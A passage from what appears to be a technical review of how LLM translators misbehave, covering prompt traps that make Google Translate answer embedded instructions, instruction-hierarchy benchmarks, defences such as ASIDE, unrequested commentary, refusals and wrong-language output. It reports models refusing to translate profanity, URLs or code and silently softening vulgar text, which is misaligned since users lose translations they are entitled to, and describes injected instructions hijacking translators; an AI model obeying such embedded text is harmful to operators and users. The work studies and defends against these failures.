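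The evidence is informal. The writer used one browser on one day, with an internet connection routed through Chicago, and one of the questions worked in about half the attempts. Several readers tried to reproduce the results. One succeeded only after turning on automatic language detection, and another failed with it on or off. A third got an answer on a desktop computer, but the mobile version of the site returned the English instruction unchanged, which was the correct output because the target language was English.

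These readers may have been using different systems. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), the problem occurred only in the new "Advanced" mode, and users could avoid it by switching back to "Classic". Google was introducing the new system gradually, which could explain many of the failed attempts. Google had not commented when the article appeared on 9 February.

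It is also unclear which model was responsible. When asked, Google Translate answered that it was a large language model trained by Google. But it also answered that it was a teacher, and when asked about its favourite film, it printed an unfilled placeholder instead of a title. These answers look like samples of what someone might say, so they are weak evidence about the system. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* likewise dismisses the system's answer that it is a particular version of Gemini as unreliable. The article also reports that another user obtained harmful content with this technique.

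The case shows that a widely used translator could fall into a prompt trap in early 2026, but there were too few tests to show how often it did. The tests also can't settle whether translation tuning works, because the LessWrong writer assumed that Google had tuned the model for translation and acknowledged that it might have done something else. The writer did not test document or website translation, where someone other than the user could have planted the instruction.

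### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers of chat models have a more general defence, which is to rank instructions by where they come from. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's system prompt takes priority over the user's message, which takes priority over material from tools, such as a retrieved web page. A translator that followed this ranking would keep translating even if the source text contained instructions to do something else, and the language of those instructions should make no difference.

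*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested whether this holds in practice by giving 13 models pairs of conflicting instructions in every combination of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. One of its four kinds of conflict closely resembles the tests in the two earlier studies. In that one, the higher-priority instruction is to translate a passage into Korean, and the lower-priority one is to answer a question about the passage. The other three concern output formats, access codes and the role the model should play.

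Their measure is the hierarchy compliance rate (HCR):

HCR = score with the conflicting instruction / score without it

If a model translates 90 out of 100 passages when there is no conflict and 45 when there is one, its HCR is 45/90, or 50 percent. Dividing by the score without a conflict keeps poor Korean from being mistaken for a failure to follow instructions.

GPT-5 scored above 95 percent in every language, averaged over the four kinds of conflict. The other models scored far lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 56 and 71 percent, and the open model Qwen3-30B between 20 and 25 percent, depending on the language of the higher-priority instruction. The models did worst when a system prompt conflicted with a user's message, averaging 45 percent, compared with 56 and 61 percent for the two kinds of conflict that involved tools. This is a problem for translation systems that put the source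 text in the user's message.

The next table covers only the conflict between translating and answering. It gives the average HCR, in percent, of six of the models, including GPT-5.

| Language | Used for the request to translate | Used for the question |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.5 | 42.1 |
| German | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| French | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| Spanish | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Chinese | 43.9 | 44.1 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 49.9 |

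Requests to translate worked best when written in English, and competing questions were hardest to override when they were in English. This agrees with the earlier finding that English questions were the most distracting, and with Google Translate's selective response to English instructions.

The effect also occurs in languages other than English. Qwen3-30B followed higher-priority instructions best when they were in Chinese, but it also had more trouble than usual ignoring lower-priority instructions in Chinese. Mistral Small showed the same pattern in German, Spanish and French. Both developers advertise their models' abilities in these languages. Improving a model in one language may therefore also make it more susceptible to malicious instructions in that language.

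Moon and colleagues also found that models handled a conflict better when the two instructions were in different languages. The advantage averaged 3 percentage points and appeared in 12 of the 13 models. They suggest that the change of language helps a model keep the instructions apart, but did not test this explanation.

If an operator tries to take advantage of this by writing the system prompt in a different language from the source text, which language they use matters more than whether the two differ. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's message and both were in English, HCR averaged 46 percent across all four kinds of conflict. It rose to 52 percent with an English system prompt and a Hindi message, but fell to 41 percent with a Hindi system prompt and an English message.

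The WMT results complicate the claim that English is the most distracting language. For translation from Czech to Ukrainian and from Japanese to Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun tested the manipulated text in both the source language and English. In the direct format, the general-purpose models answered 23 percentage points less often when the text was in English. This may have been because English stood out from the sample translations, which were in Czech and Ukrainian or in Japanese and Chinese. That explanation is tentative, because the results cover only two language pairs and rely on an unreliable judge.

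The online translators did worse with English text in most of the formats, but apparently not because they followed it as an instruction more often. In the four task-switch formats, the share of their output in the correct language was 30 to 65 percentage points lower for English text, while the share of outputs that were answers changed by less than 10 points. A system set to translate from Czech may leave English text unchanged.

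A good score on the instruction hierarchy test does not prove that a model is a safe translator. The scoring program counts an output as a translation if it contains at least 15 percent of the short letter and word sequences in a Korean reference. It ignores extra text, so a model that translated the passage and then answered the question would pass. The test also presents the question as a separate instruction that the model is supposed to ignore. In a real prompt trap, the instruction is part of the source text, so a model that ignored it would leave part of the text untranslated.

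### Separating instructions from data

Another approach, described in *ASIDE* (2025), changes how the model represents its input by rotating the vectors of all data tokens before they reach the first layer. The word "answer" then has different vectors in the operator's instruction and the source text, so the model can distinguish the two from the start. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its initial training. After ordinary instruction tuning, with no special safety training, the modified models separated instructions from data better than standard ones.

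The rotation depends on where a token comes from, not its language, so in principle it should work equally well for English and Hindi. It also suits translation because the operator's software can always identify which part of the prompt is the source text. But the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and if nearly all its training examples are in English, the separation may be weaker in other languages. The manipulated TruthfulQA questions would test this well because they exist in several languages and a correct output must translate the embedded instruction.

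## How often do models add explanations, labels or other unrequested text?

A model that avoids every prompt trap may still add unrequested text to a correct translation. How often this happens ranges from almost never to nearly every time, depending on the model, but a few extra words in the prompt remove most of the difference between models. Qian and Scherrer compared three prompts by having 12 open models translate 66,000 sentences, 3,000 for each of 22 language pairs. The sentences came from TED talks, Swiss press releases and other collections of translated text. Ten of the pairs, such as Arabic to Hebrew, did not involve English.

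### The noise rate

Their main measure is the noise rate:

Noise rate = |E ∪ W| / N

N is the number of outputs, E is the set of outputs with explanatory text, and W is the set in the wrong language. The union (∪) counts an output in both sets once. If 20 of 100 outputs contain an explanation, 10 are in the wrong language and 6 have both faults, the noise rate is 24 percent.

A program finds E by searching for English phrases such as "here is" and "the translation is", and for headings, lists and long remarks in brackets. It finds W by running the fastText language identifier on the whole output, with a confidence threshold of 60 percent.

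These rules can cause false alarms because the program also searches for "please", "if you" and "you can", which may belong in a correct English translation. Six of the 22 pairs translate into English. If one in ten of those translations contained such a phrase, false alarms alone would produce a noise rate of 2.7 percent. No model scored below 3.19 percent with any prompt, so the cleanest models may add almost no unrequested text. The program can also miss noise, such as a short explanation in French.

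### What models add

Qian and Scherrer gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the 792,000 outputs from the prompt that produced the most noise. Claude grouped the noise into 12 patterns and estimated how common each was. The researchers checked the patterns and examples by hand but could not check the frequencies because there were too many outputs.

| Pattern | Estimated share of noise |
|---|---|
| Explanation of words, grammar or pronunciation | 33% |
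| Alternative translations | 15% |
| Off-topic reply | 12% |
| Introductory sentence | 9% |
| Source text repeated with the translation | 7% |
| Wrong language | 7% |
| Language label, such as "Chinese:" | 7% |
| Extra punctuation | 3% |
| Code-block markers | 3% |
| Brackets or other special formatting | 2% |
| "Translation:" label | 1% |
| Cultural note | 1% |

A second model's estimates gave a similar ranking of the patterns (rank correlation 0.84). The shares still depend on which models the researchers chose, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google's gemma-3-27b-it wrote most of the explanations.

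Models are especially likely to add unrequested text when the source text is short. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined eight models' translations from the 2024 WMT competition. When a model added commentary, it usually offered several translations, often with notes on when each would fit. The main cause of this commentary was a short source text with too little context.

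An answer that offers several translations can be useful, because a two-word message may need different translations in different situations and a person using a chatbot may want to see the options. Briakou and colleagues therefore object to treating all added text as an error.

Added text can also change which model appears to be best. On an automatic quality score, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for two of eight target languages. When the researchers excluded every source text for which any model had refused or added something, Gemini was in the top group for six. This removed less than 13 percent of the texts for each language.

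### Asking for the translation only

Qian and Scherrer's first prompt is the bare pattern of two language labels that Zhang and colleagues used with GLM-130B. The second is a plain request, "Translate the following German into English:", with the language names changed as needed. The third adds "and only output the target text" to that request. The table gives noise rates in percent for nine of the models.

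| Model | Labels | Plain request | Target text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b-it | 97.32 | 99.73 | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.72 | not tested | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.62 | 28.05 | 9.06 |
| t5gemma-xl (4B) | 46.32 | 27.64 | 17.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.58 | 69.54 | 7.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.75 | 15.90 | 4.19 |
| aya-expanse-32b | 16.63 | 31.71 | 3.65 |
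| Tower-Plus-72B | 5.15 | 5.26 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.65 | 3.77 | 3.79 |

A plain request did not reliably prevent unrequested text. Llama and Aya added much more of it with a plain request than with the labels, although the request stated the task more clearly. Gemma almost always added text unless the prompt told it not to, in which case it rarely did. It could evidently produce a bare translation, but its training had apparently taught it to include commentary as part of a helpful answer.

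Two of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 and t5gemma, stayed noisier than most even with the third prompt. Size does not fully explain this, because the equally small Qwen3-4B had little noise with any prompt, while the older and much larger Qwen2.5-32B still had 9 percent. Most models ran with a temperature and nucleus threshold of 1, and lower settings might have produced less noise.

### English explanations and the wrong-language figures

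With the label prompt, gemma-3-27b-it had a wrong-language rate of 31.82 percent. This rate may overstate how many translations were in the wrong language, because fastText gives one label to the whole output. A short Chinese translation followed by a long English explanation may count as English.

The published rates make it possible to calculate how often the two faults coincide:

Overlap = explanation rate + wrong-language rate − noise rate

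For Gemma, this is 97.32 + 31.82 − 97.32, or 31.82 percent, so every output flagged for the wrong language was also flagged for an explanation. The table shows the same calculation for five models. Its last column gives the wrong-language rate for the third prompt. All figures are percentages of outputs.

| Model | Wrong language, labels | Also flagged as explanation | No explanation detected | Wrong language, target text only |
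|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b-it | 31.82 | 31.82 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11.65 | 10.10 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15.22 | 13.53 | 1.69 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.67 | 10.56 | 11.11 | 4.03 |
| t5gemma-xl | 25.41 | 12.97 | 12.44 | 14.23 |

English explanations probably account for nearly all of Gemma's wrong-language outputs and most of DeepSeek's, since both models' wrong-language rates almost disappeared when the explanations did. But T5gemma still produced 14 percent of its outputs in the wrong language after the third prompt cut its explanation rate from 34 to 4 percent.

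The overlap is only an approximate correction. An answer entirely in English could receive both flags if it contained "you can", and a good translation would look like a genuine language error if the program missed the explanation added to it. Gemma's rate equals 7/22 to two decimal places with both the label prompt and the plain request, as if the program had flagged nearly every output for seven language pairs and almost none for the rest. Exactly seven pairs have a target language with a non-Latin script, which may explain the rate, but Qian and Scherrer do not give rates for individual pairs.

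### Extracting the clean translation

Developers cannot always change the prompt, and old outputs may need cleaning before scoring. Qian and Scherrer built the TransClean benchmark to test software that does this cleaning. It has 9,900 outputs, each paired with a clean version.

Most of the benchmark is artificial. The researchers took 100 human translations for each language pair and made three noisy versions of each, one with added formatting, one with added content and one with both. They inserted most of the formatting with simple rules and had GPT-5-mini write the rest of the noise by imitating real examples. Including the unaltered translations, the benchmark has 8,800 items. When the noise is an off-topic reply or a wrong-language output, the correct result is an empty string.

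The other 1,100 items are real noisy outputs, 50 for each pair. Three language models extracted a clean translation from each, and the researchers accepted any version that at least two of them agreed on. No two models agreed on 29 percent of the items. The researchers checked nearly half of these, in languages they knew, and found Gemma 4's version acceptable every time, so they used Gemma 4's version for all of them.

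They then tested two ways of recovering the translation. The span-based method splits an output at its line breaks and scores each line against the source text with COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference. It keeps the highest-scoring line and removes labels and similar formatting. The other method is to give the noisy output to another language model and ask for only the translation. The table shows the percentage of results that exactly matched the clean version.

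| Method | Already clean | Formatting added | Content added | Both added | Real noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span-based | 100.0 | 83.7 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 93.7 | 89.9 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 52.2 |
| aya-expanse-32b | 59.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 51.4 |

The span-based method was good at removing the formatting it had rules for but did badly on real outputs, where the noise was less predictable. It also works only for short texts, because it keeps a single line and would discard most of a translation with several paragraphs.

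The language models handled real noise better. Qwen3.5 had an advantage on these items because it was one of the three models that supplied the correct answers. But Aya was not one of them and scored almost the same, so the advantage was probably small.

Exact matching counts even a changed comma as a failure. Aya lost many points because it reworded about 40 percent of the translations that were already clean. This rewording also makes its detection score of 99.7 percent misleading, because the benchmark counts any change to an output as a detection of noise. All the real outputs are noisy, so a program that changed every output would score 100 percent.

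Extraction can do more harm than good when noise is rare. If 30 of 1,000 translations are noisy, Qwen3.5 might restore about half of them exactly, but at the rate in the table it would also alter about 61 of the 970 clean ones, though many of those changes would be trivial. Asking for only the target text in the prompt is a better first step, with extraction reserved for outputs that look suspicious.

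### Refusals to translate

Asking for only the translation does not help if the model refuses to translate. In the 2024 competition, Briakou and colleagues found that refusals were the most common departure from a plain translation. Claude 3.5 mostly refused to translate text that it treated as harmful or copyrighted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large more often refused to translate web addresses, emoji and code. Some other models returned nothing. Social media posts accounted for 68 percent of the refusals.

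Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused requests on four collections of online posts. Without special instructions, the model refused at most 3 percent of requests in any collection. When the prompt included detailed guidelines on slang, spelling and swearing, refusals rose to as much as 8 percent on two collections of French posts. They stayed at or below 4 percent on football tweets and on Reddit posts from which explicit material had been removed.

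The instruction to preserve profanity, which was in all the guidelines, probably caused the increase. The prompt also included "Output only the translation" and an instruction to translate short or incomplete text as it stood. Llama refused stand-alone hashtags and usernames too, so offensive content was not the only trigger.

The translation model TowerInstruct did not refuse in this way, but it largely ignored the guidelines. Gemma 2 tended to soften offensive language instead. It translated a vulgar French complaint about being woken up as "I had a rough awakening." A user could easily miss this change, unlike a refusal.

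Refusals matter most to people who need offensive text translated, such as content moderators. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, examined systems that translate posts into English and then check them for abuse. Further training on translation data reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. The researchers used software to detect these refusals. Human annotators confirmed all the cases they checked in German and Thai but only 40 percent in Levantine Arabic, so refusal rates measured by software alone can be too high.

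Whether a system returns a translation can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that one system translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked the Czech translation. Such failures were rare on this general-purpose test. GPT-3.5 returned empty responses for 0.55 percent of translations, and PaLM 2 did so for 0.12 percent.

Refusal rates can be much higher in a related task, rewriting hate speech without the abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on this task in English and found refusal rates of 2.7 to 32.5 percent, depending on the model and dataset. The texts were chosen for their offensiveness, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary translation. None of the translation studies covers a model released in 2026.

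### Format instructions outside English

Many users ask for a particular language and also a format, such as three bullet points, a word limit or JSON. The usual test of whether models comply with format requests is IFEval, which has 541 English prompts with requirements that a program can check. Adapting it to other languages is difficult because some instructions don't apply. For example, Chinese has no capital letters, so a model can't be told to write in them.

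For *M-IFEval*, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) wrote new prompts in Spanish, French and Japanese. OpenAI's o1 followed 93 percent of the Spanish instructions, 91 percent of the French and 76 percent of the Japanese, compared with 87 percent of the English instructions in IFEval. The prompts differed between languages, so these scores do not show that o1 follows instructions better in Spanish than in English.

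Most of the drop in Japanese came from instructions that apply only to that language. On instruction types shared with IFEval, o1 scored 85 percent in Japanese. Across all eight models, only 14 percent of answers obeyed a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts, and none of the Spanish answers used the letter "ñ" the requested number of times. Models failed much less often on ordinary formatting instructions.

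The gap is wider in languages with little training data. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90 percent in English and 62 percent in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 91 and 38 percent. Scores on format instructions alone averaged 89 percent in Chinese and 82 percent in Arabic. When a Malay prompt asked for a five-day itinerary in three bullet points, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote a short poem instead.

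Poor translations of the test prompts may exaggerate such gaps. Zeng and colleagues conclude that testing with machine-translated prompts underestimates accuracy by 7 to 22 percent, though the average they report for Yoruba rose only from 19.8 to 22.1 percent with adapted prompts.

Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, provide a more controlled comparison using newer models. They used the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indian languages. Native speakers had to check the translations, partly because the translation model sometimes obeyed a prompt that said "summarize" instead of translating it. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each model followed every instruction.

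| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 |

Even the best models lost 5 or 6 points, and the smallest model in the table lost more than half of its score. The models mostly followed format instructions and avoided forbidden words, but had trouble including required ones. For Hindi, the average gap with English was 28 points when the prompt asked for an English reply with particular capitalisation, and 11 to 16 points for other kinds of instruction, including length limits. Some models answered in Hindi, and others answered in English but got the capitals wrong.

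When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, Gemma models often added a translation or a Latin-letter spelling in brackets. This broke the instruction to use only one language, though a reader might welcome it.

These tests change the language of the instruction and the expected answer together. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, separated the two by writing each translation request in seven languages while keeping the source and target languages fixed. The requests might specify a list of required terms, a style, or a JSON or HTML structure to preserve. The score for each output is:

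Score = product of pass/fail checks × average of graded scores

A translation with a broken JSON structure scores zero, however good its style. The language of the instruction made little difference to the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged between 0.90 and 0.93 on requests with a single requirement. Qwen3.5 0.8B, the smallest model, ranged from 0.36 with Korean instructions to 0.47 with English ones. However, the benchmark covers only seven widely used languages and has no length limits.

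Combining requirements was a bigger problem. Scores for preserving a structure were above 0.94 when that was the only requirement, but fell to between 0.55 and 0.72 when there were others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 0.72.

According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best model filled in only 83 percent of the values correctly when working from text. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), models had to grade other models' output and return the result in JSON. Some produced malformed JSON for about 15 percent of prompts. Failures were slightly more common when the prompt was not in English, though no particular language stood out. Some models returned empty results 80 percent of the time but stopped doing so after a change of prompting strategy.

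## What happens inside the model when it picks the wrong language?

A model can output a word in the wrong language for two reasons. Sampling may randomly pick a lower-ranked word from another language, even though the model scored a suitable word highest. Or the model may make an error in its own computation and score a word in the wrong language highest.

### Bad luck in sampling

The table shows the "quick brown" example from Marchisio and colleagues. For each candidate word, it lists the model's score, the word's probability, and its chance of selection after nucleus sampling with a threshold of 75 percent has removed the least likely words.

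| Candidate | Score | Probability, temperature 0.5 | Chance of selection | Probability, temperature 1.0 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 55.9% | 66.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% |
| dog | 0.20 | 18.6% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| cube | −0.10 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Chinese word for fox | −0.20 | 8.4% | 0 | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| after | −0.30 | 6.9% | 0 | 12.8% | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the Chinese word's probability is e^(−0.20), or 0.82, divided by 5.80, the total for all five candidates, which gives 14.1 percent. The top three words, all English, add up to just under the threshold, so the software includes the Chinese word too, which brings the total to 87.2 percent. It then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1, which raises the Chinese word's probability to 14.1/87.2, or 16.2 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the top three words add up to 84.8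 percent, which meets the threshold, so the software leaves the Chinese word out.

In this example, the model picks the wrong word because the distribution is flat, meaning several candidates have similar probabilities. Marchisio and colleagues checked whether the distribution is also flat at real confusion points. They had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7, with 100 tokens per answer, and examined all 1,500 sampled tokens. English appeared in five of the answers, at nine confusion points. At one of them, the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate but had a 22 percent chance of being selected.

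At the nine confusion points, where the language switched, the model was choosing among 3.56 tokens on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The entropy of the token probabilities averaged 1.228 at these points and 0.356 elsewhere. Overall, the probabilities were no flatter in answers that contained English than in the others, and the difference appeared only at the confusion points.

Nine switch points in five answers from one model in one language are very little evidence, and several come from the same answer, so they are not independent. Part of the difference also comes from the comparison itself, because the software can draw a lower-ranked token only where more than one token is available. The averages also don't show how many of the other 1,491 positions had equally flat distributions without a switch. The study supports the idea that flat distributions make switches possible, but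 it can't show how reliably they predict one.

It does show how a rare event can spoil many answers. Nine switches in 1,500 draws is a rate of 0.6 percent. At that rate, 45 percent of 100-token answers would contain at least one switch if switches were independent. The actual share was a third, because some answers had more than one.

### When the wrong word ranks first

Sampling does not fully explain why models pick the wrong language. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on translation tasks that tended to trigger confusion. At 56.74 percent of the confusion points, the wrong-language token was already ranked first, so always choosing the top-ranked token would still have produced an error.

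A token in the right language was among the model's top three candidates 99.29 percent of the time, though it was not necessarily the right word.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for Command R, because Marchisio and colleagues counted only positions where the output switched language, while Zhang and colleagues also count positions where a token from another language was among the candidates. Marchisio and colleagues' stricter definition would probably give a higher share of first-ranked errors, since a first-ranked token is more likely to be output.

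Whole answers in the wrong language are even harder to attribute to chance. Llama 3 70B failed on all 100 Korean prompts in the Language Confusion Benchmark at a temperature of only 0.3. Random sampling alone would have produced Korean at least occasionally, so something earlier in the computation must have favoured English. Part of the cause may be quite simple, since tokens from widely used languages tend to have longer output vectors, which can raise their scores.

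### Reading the intermediate layers

The largest version of Llama 2 updates its vectors in 80 layers. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position, h, with an output vector u for each token t in its vocabulary:

P(t) is proportional to e^(uₜ · h)

The vector has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can take it from an earlier layer, rescale it in the usual way and apply the formula to it. This ranks the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The method is called the logit lens, since a token's score is called a "logit".

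In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on prompts with one obvious answer. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then ends with "fleur" and a blank, which the model should fill with the Chinese character for "flower". The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English equivalent, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly.

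In the 80-layer model, the lens showed three phases when the task was to translate into Chinese. Up to about layer 40, the probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the English word was the most likely, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that when Llama 2 translates French into Chinese, its middle layers represent the concept of a flower, together with information about the context and the language required. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates into English first, because the logit lens detects only the part of the vector that resembles an output token, and in the middle layers much of the vector does not. In their interpretation, the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, probably because English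 made up almost 90 percent of the training text and Chinese 0.13 percent.

Single words in an artificial list are a limited test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not.

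The share of words that passed through English varied by model. In Mandarin output, it was 71 percent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent in Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained for 23 languages. A few words in the European languages, such as the Dutch "water", are spelled the same in English, so the method can't distinguish the two languages for those words.

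Schut and colleagues tested whether the English words that appear in a model's middle layers affect its output or are only a by-product. While the model was writing, they added a vector for a topic to its internal vectors. Such a vector can be as simple as the difference between the vectors for "love" and "hate", and it works if a word on the chosen topic appears in the sentence. When the output was not in English, vectors computed from English text still generally worked better than vectors computed from text in the output language. This is good evidence that the English-leaning representation influences what the model writes.

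They also blended the internal vectors for the same question in two languages, such as English and German versions of a question about a capital city. The models could still give the right city, but the language of the answer changed with the blend, and the models leaned towards English. A model can therefore get the answer right and still give it in the wrong language.

### Is English necessary?

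These results come from models trained mostly on English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They also trained one model with no English.

To see what each layer was doing, the researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into features, recurring patterns that are each active on only some texts. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the five languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared by several. The same was true of the model without English, where sharing was highest in layers 5 and 6. Sharing in the middle layers therefore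 doesn't depend on English, although training mostly on English can pull the shared features toward it.

Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the late layers that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. They switched off these features for one language and added those for another. The token in the new language rose much higher in the ranking, but it usually took further adjustments to reach the top. In models where English dominated, they also found fewer such features for English than for other languages, and they suggest that English acts as a default that needs less explicit marking. If so, a model would tend to produce English when its language features are weak.

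The main models in the study had 68 million and 178 million parameters. The same layer pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, which is still far smaller than any leading chat model.

### The translation barrier

If a model first forms an answer and then converts it into the requested language, either stage can fail. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that failures in the second stage cause much of the poor output in languages with little training data. They tested Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on translating 400 single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs).

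They used the logit lens to look for a correct answer before the final layer. A Marathi translation of the Spanish word for "cat" counted as solved if any intermediate layer produced a word for "cat" in any of the 36 languages except Spanish. The share of failures due to conversion is then:

Share = (words solved in an intermediate layer − words correct in the output) / words wrong in the output

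Suppose a model solves 300 of 400 words in an intermediate layer but gets only 120 right in the output. Conversion then accounts for 180 (300 − 120) of the 280 wrong answers, or 64 percent.

By this measure, conversion caused more than half of the failures in 65 percent of language pairs for Aya and 78 percent for Llama. From Spanish to Marathi, it accounted for 91 percent of Llama's failures. But when Aya translated from Telugu, most failures happened before conversion. The answer appeared in an intermediate layer for only 25 percent of Telugu words, compared with 85 percent of Spanish ones. In a small test, Llama 3.1 70B had a lower share of conversion failures than the 8B model, but the share was still high.

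English was the most common language among the correct intermediate answers, but it made up only 31 percent of them in Aya and 49 percent in Llama. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages, so "thinking in English" is too simple a description, at least for these two models. Schut and colleagues could not have seen the other languages because they looked only for English equivalents.

The measure probably overstates the role of conversion. An intermediate answer can match a reference word in any of 35 languages at any of several layers, while the output has to match in one language at the last layer. The reference words came from Google Translate, so a correct Marathi synonym missing from the list would count as a conversion failure.

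A more important limitation for understanding wrong-language output is that a conversion failure can be a wrong Marathi word, a meaningless string or a correct word in Hindi, and only the last is off-target output. Bafna and colleagues also observed the layers without changing them. Their results better explain why a model may write bad Marathi than why it writes English instead.

### Changing one token in Llama3-8B

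Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied wrong-language output directly and intervened at several points. They compared the chat version of Llama3-8B, which often wrongly switches to English, with a version that another developer had tuned further on many languages. On the monolingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark, 36.5 percent of the original model's responses were in the right language on every line, compared with 96.8 percent of the multilingual version's.

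In their first experiment, they replaced one token in each faulty response, the confusion point, with the token the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5 to 68.9 percent, closing more than half of the gap between the two models. In Italian it rose from 34 to 86 percent, but in Korean only from 23 to 45.

A single token can have such a large effect because, once an answer has begun in English, English is the most natural way to continue. The scores suggest that most faulty responses slipped into the wrong language at or near the start and stayed in it. Only 39.9 percent of the original model's lines were in the right language, hardly more than its share of fully correct responses. If all responses had the same number of lines, about 95 percent of the lines in the faulty ones would have been in the wrong language.

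The replacement token came from a better model, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama3-8B could have produced it on its own. Nearly a third of the responses still failed, either because the new token was not enough to set the language or because the model switched again later.

### Failure in the last layers

Nie and colleagues next looked at the layers just before each confusion point in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese responses. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a correction for each layer. Each correction is trained to make that layer's prediction resemble the final one. At every layer, they counted how many of the ten most likely tokens were English and how many were in the requested language.

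English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and faulty responses. In the successful ones, tokens in the requested language overtook English in the last few layers, while in the faulty ones English stayed ahead or even gained.

The result for the very last layer is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected the faulty responses for switching language at that point. The similarity between the two groups until shortly before the end is more informative. The details are less certain, because the researchers identified the language of single tokens with fastText, which is unreliable on short text. This is a particular problem for Portuguese and Turkish, which share most of their letters with English. Wendler and colleagues had also avoided the tuned lens, since training it to match the final output could hide English in the middle layers, but Nie and colleagues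 used it and still found plenty of English there.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for examining and adjusting models, reports that researchers have also traced inconsistent factual answers across languages to these same layers, where the model makes its late transition into a specific language.

### Switching off a hundred neurons

The second intervention targeted individual neurons. Each layer of Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons in its feed-forward part, the part that processes each position separately. Each neuron adds its own small vector to the total. Nie and colleagues defined a neuron's importance for a token w as the change in the token's log probability when they added the neuron's vector v to the rest:

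Importance = log P(w, with v) − log P(w, without v)

If a neuron raises the probability of the wrong-language token from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, its importance is log(0.25/0.20), or 0.22 with natural logarithms. The most important neurons at confusion points were concentrated in the final layers. In the multilingual version of the model, most of these neurons were much less important.

The researchers then set the output of 100 neurons to zero while the model wrote. They tried three ways of choosing the neurons. The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages other than English.

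| Neurons switched off | Average | Russian | German | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| Most often important | 35.8 | 27.7 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
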